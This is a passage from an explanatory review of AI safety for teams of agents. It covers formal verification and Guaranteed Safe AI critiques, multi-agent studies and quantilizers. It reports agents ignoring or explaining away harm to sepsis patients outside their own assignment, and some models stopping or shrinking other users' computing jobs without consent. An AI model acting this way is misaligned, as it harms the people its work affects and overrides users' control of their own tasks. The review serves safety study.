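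Dickson expects the most serious AI threats to be harder still to rule out by proof, because they involve people. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't spread misinformation, a verifier would have to model everyone who might receive it. It would also need a definition of misinformation that covers a genuine photograph shown out of context. The amount of data needed to model people is a further obstacle, since a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

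Adversaries make the specification difficult too. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepts that a developer could prove a program free of many kinds of bugs, but it is much harder to prove that the program's innocent-looking messages will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server. The specification would have to cover every way the rest of the world can break, and a larger safety margin can't make up for a hazard missing from the costs.

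*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a world model must be *sound* but doesn't have to be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a guarantee if the prediction is always true. Similarly, a check on synthetic DNA could test whether any protein the DNA codes for would help a virus enter a human cell, without simulating a human body. Ammann concedes that this check would block some useful gene therapies and is beyond current capabilities. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, suggests a simpler rule under which a synthesiser makes only sequences on an approved list.

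Ammann also describes a way to verify less, by checking only that a simpler, trusted controller could still restore safety after the AI system's next couple of steps. Similarly, Li and Azizan's robots may act only if their safety policies could take over afterwards.

Some of Dickson's criticism targets a stronger claim than the proposal makes. Martinez Suñé points out that a specification can permit a small probability of harm, so the approach doesn't require zero risk. Dalrymple and colleagues defend the proposal less convincingly, arguing that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the system's own model might be unreadable, and they doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate.

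The replies work best for narrow domains. Ammann considers the approach suitable for power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes verified software but does not consider it a substitute for AI safety work. A commenter on Ammann's reply objects that supporters cite closed domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but cite general AI when arguing that guarantees are important. This objection applies to most teams of language-model agents, which work in ordinary language and deal with people. Verified software could still protect specific things these teams use, such as a network connection.

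### When nobody checks the whole system

Without a proof, developers have to rely on tests, and they often test one agent at a time. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined whether good behaviour by a single agent carries over to a team of agents running on the same model. The study tested five versions of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

In one task, the agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager divided it among eight coders, who shared a workspace but couldn't message one another. Each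 combination of model and set-up typically had about 30 runs.

The two goals conflict by design. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating at least 95% of the sepsis cases means treating 27 patients, which raises the average cost to at least $1,445. An average budget of $1,000 covers treatment for only 14 patients, half of the cases. If both goals are constraints, no policy can satisfy them both, so the test measures which goal the agents give up.

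A second task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation in the second. The table shows how much lower the average score was for teams than for single agents.

| Model | Sepsis (percentage points) | News (percentage points) |
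|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Neither a single-agent test nor a team's result on another task would have predicted how its teams behaved.

To explain the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Single agents scored 24 percentage points higher than teams on the sepsis task after adjustment for the model used. Adjusting for these three behaviours as well reduced the difference to 4 points, so they statistically account for 84% of the gap.

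Srinivasan and colleagues call this pattern *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents kept to their own part of the job and often ignored harm elsewhere, explained it away or left it to others. The analysis is correlational, and the model that labelled the transcripts was given each run's outcome in advance, which may have influenced the labels. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

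Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder responsible for the whole system and able to change any file. On the sepsis task, this combination brought teams back into the range of single agents. On the news task, it came close to doing so for every model except Opus 4.6. In ten further tasks that involved writing consulting proposals, teams of Opus 4.1 agents scored clearly worse on ethics than a single agent, but teams with an independent ethics lead scored better than the single agent. The gaps between teams and single agents were smaller for most other models.

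Unlike the robots at the tips of the lens, these teams were not stuck. In the sepsis task, any coder could have tested the whole program and edited the shared files. The safety lead helped by making one agent responsible for that work.

### One agent for each user

The agents in those teams all worked towards the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different users but draw on one shared resource. It compared a coordinator agent that serves all the users with teams in which each user has a separate agent. The study covered five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba and 77 scenarios in four simulated environments, usually with 20 runs per scenario and set-up.

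The table gives results for two Claude models, with teams whose members could send one another messages.

| Shared resource | Measure of success | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | value of finished jobs, as a share of the optimum | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | value of merged changes, as a share of the optimum | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
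| Clinic calendar | urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The first two rows compare the agents with the best feasible plan, which Paliskara and colleagues could calculate because they had built the environments. Even the coordinator fell far short of that plan with the computing budget. In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged a group order or booking, and the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

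Larger teams were less active. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% when the number of users sharing the computing budget rose from 4 to 16. OpenAI and Alibaba models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually had higher group scores, so a high group score does not rule out harm to individual users.

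Communication did not reliably help either. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases without messages and 70% with them, on the runs that allow a direct comparison. In the group bookings, someone almost always sent the special request to the agent that completed the booking, but it arrived in time in only 47% to 67% of runs.

Different changes helped in different environments. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. For group bookings, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% when the runs were simply repeated. Giving one agent sole control of checkout led to success in only 47%.

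*Worse Together* mostly measures how well the group performs, although a missed urgent appointment is also a safety failure. It shows that agents able to handle each request can still serve their users badly as a group. *Aligning AI Teams* shows more directly that a model that behaves safely as a single agent may not do so when several copies divide the work. Neither study tests a formal guarantee, because neither proves a bound from an environment model or checks whether an agent could improve the outcome by changing only its own policy. The evidence therefore counts against inferring group safety from individual safety, but not against theorems about a joint policy, which don't make that inference.

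### Stopping short on purpose

An agent that pursues its objective too well can also be dangerous if the objective leaves something out. The *New paper* announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the example of an agent whose objective is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016), written at MIRI, proposes agents that deliberately stop short of the optimum.

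A *quantilizer* chooses a plan in three steps:

1. It starts from a base distribution, which gives each plan a the probability b(a). This might describe how trusted people would act.
2. It ranks the plans by its objective.
3. It keeps the highest-ranked plans that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and draws one of them at random in proportion to b(a).

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For any harm that is never negative, it follows that

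expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of the base distribution / q

This bound doesn't require a model of the environment, and it covers harms that nobody has defined or measured. Suppose trusted people would be equally likely to choose any of 100 plans. One plan exploits a flaw in the objective, ranks first and causes 1,000 units of harm, while the others are harmless. The people would cause 10 units of harm on average, and a maximiser would cause 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would pick at random from the ten highest-ranked plans and cause 100 on average.

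A smaller q makes the agent more effective but riskier. The bound also depends on the base distribution, so it gives little protection if the trusted people would themselves cause serious harm. *Explained Simply Quantilizers* describes the idea as promising but still theoretical.

The bound is weaker for a team if each agent draws its action separately. Suppose harm occurs only when two agents both take a risky action, and under the base distribution each takes it independently 10% of the time, so the probability of harm is 1%. If both agents rank the risky action first, two separate quantilizers with q = 0.1 will always take it, and the probability of harm rises to 100%. A single quantilizer that ranked the pair's joint plans would keep it to at most 10%, but the agents would have to share the random draw.

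Dalrymple and colleagues limit optimisation in another way, by requiring a safety specification that a system can satisfy completely. Once the system meets it, further optimisation brings no gain. They still warn that a measurable proxy for harm may track real harm in normal situations but fail under strong optimisation.

Settling for a local optimum because the global one is too hard to find gives no comparable protection. Suppose the two robots' inspections at site B are worthless, but the objective counts them anyway. The real reward then comes only from inspections at A and equals 2pq. On the arc of equilibria along A's floor, 2pq is always 1/8, the lowest real reward of any feasible policy. The best product policy, (1/4, 1/4), and the weaker equilibrium, (1/6, 3/8), are both on this arc. An algorithm that settles for the weaker one gets less modelled reward but exploits the error just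 as fully.
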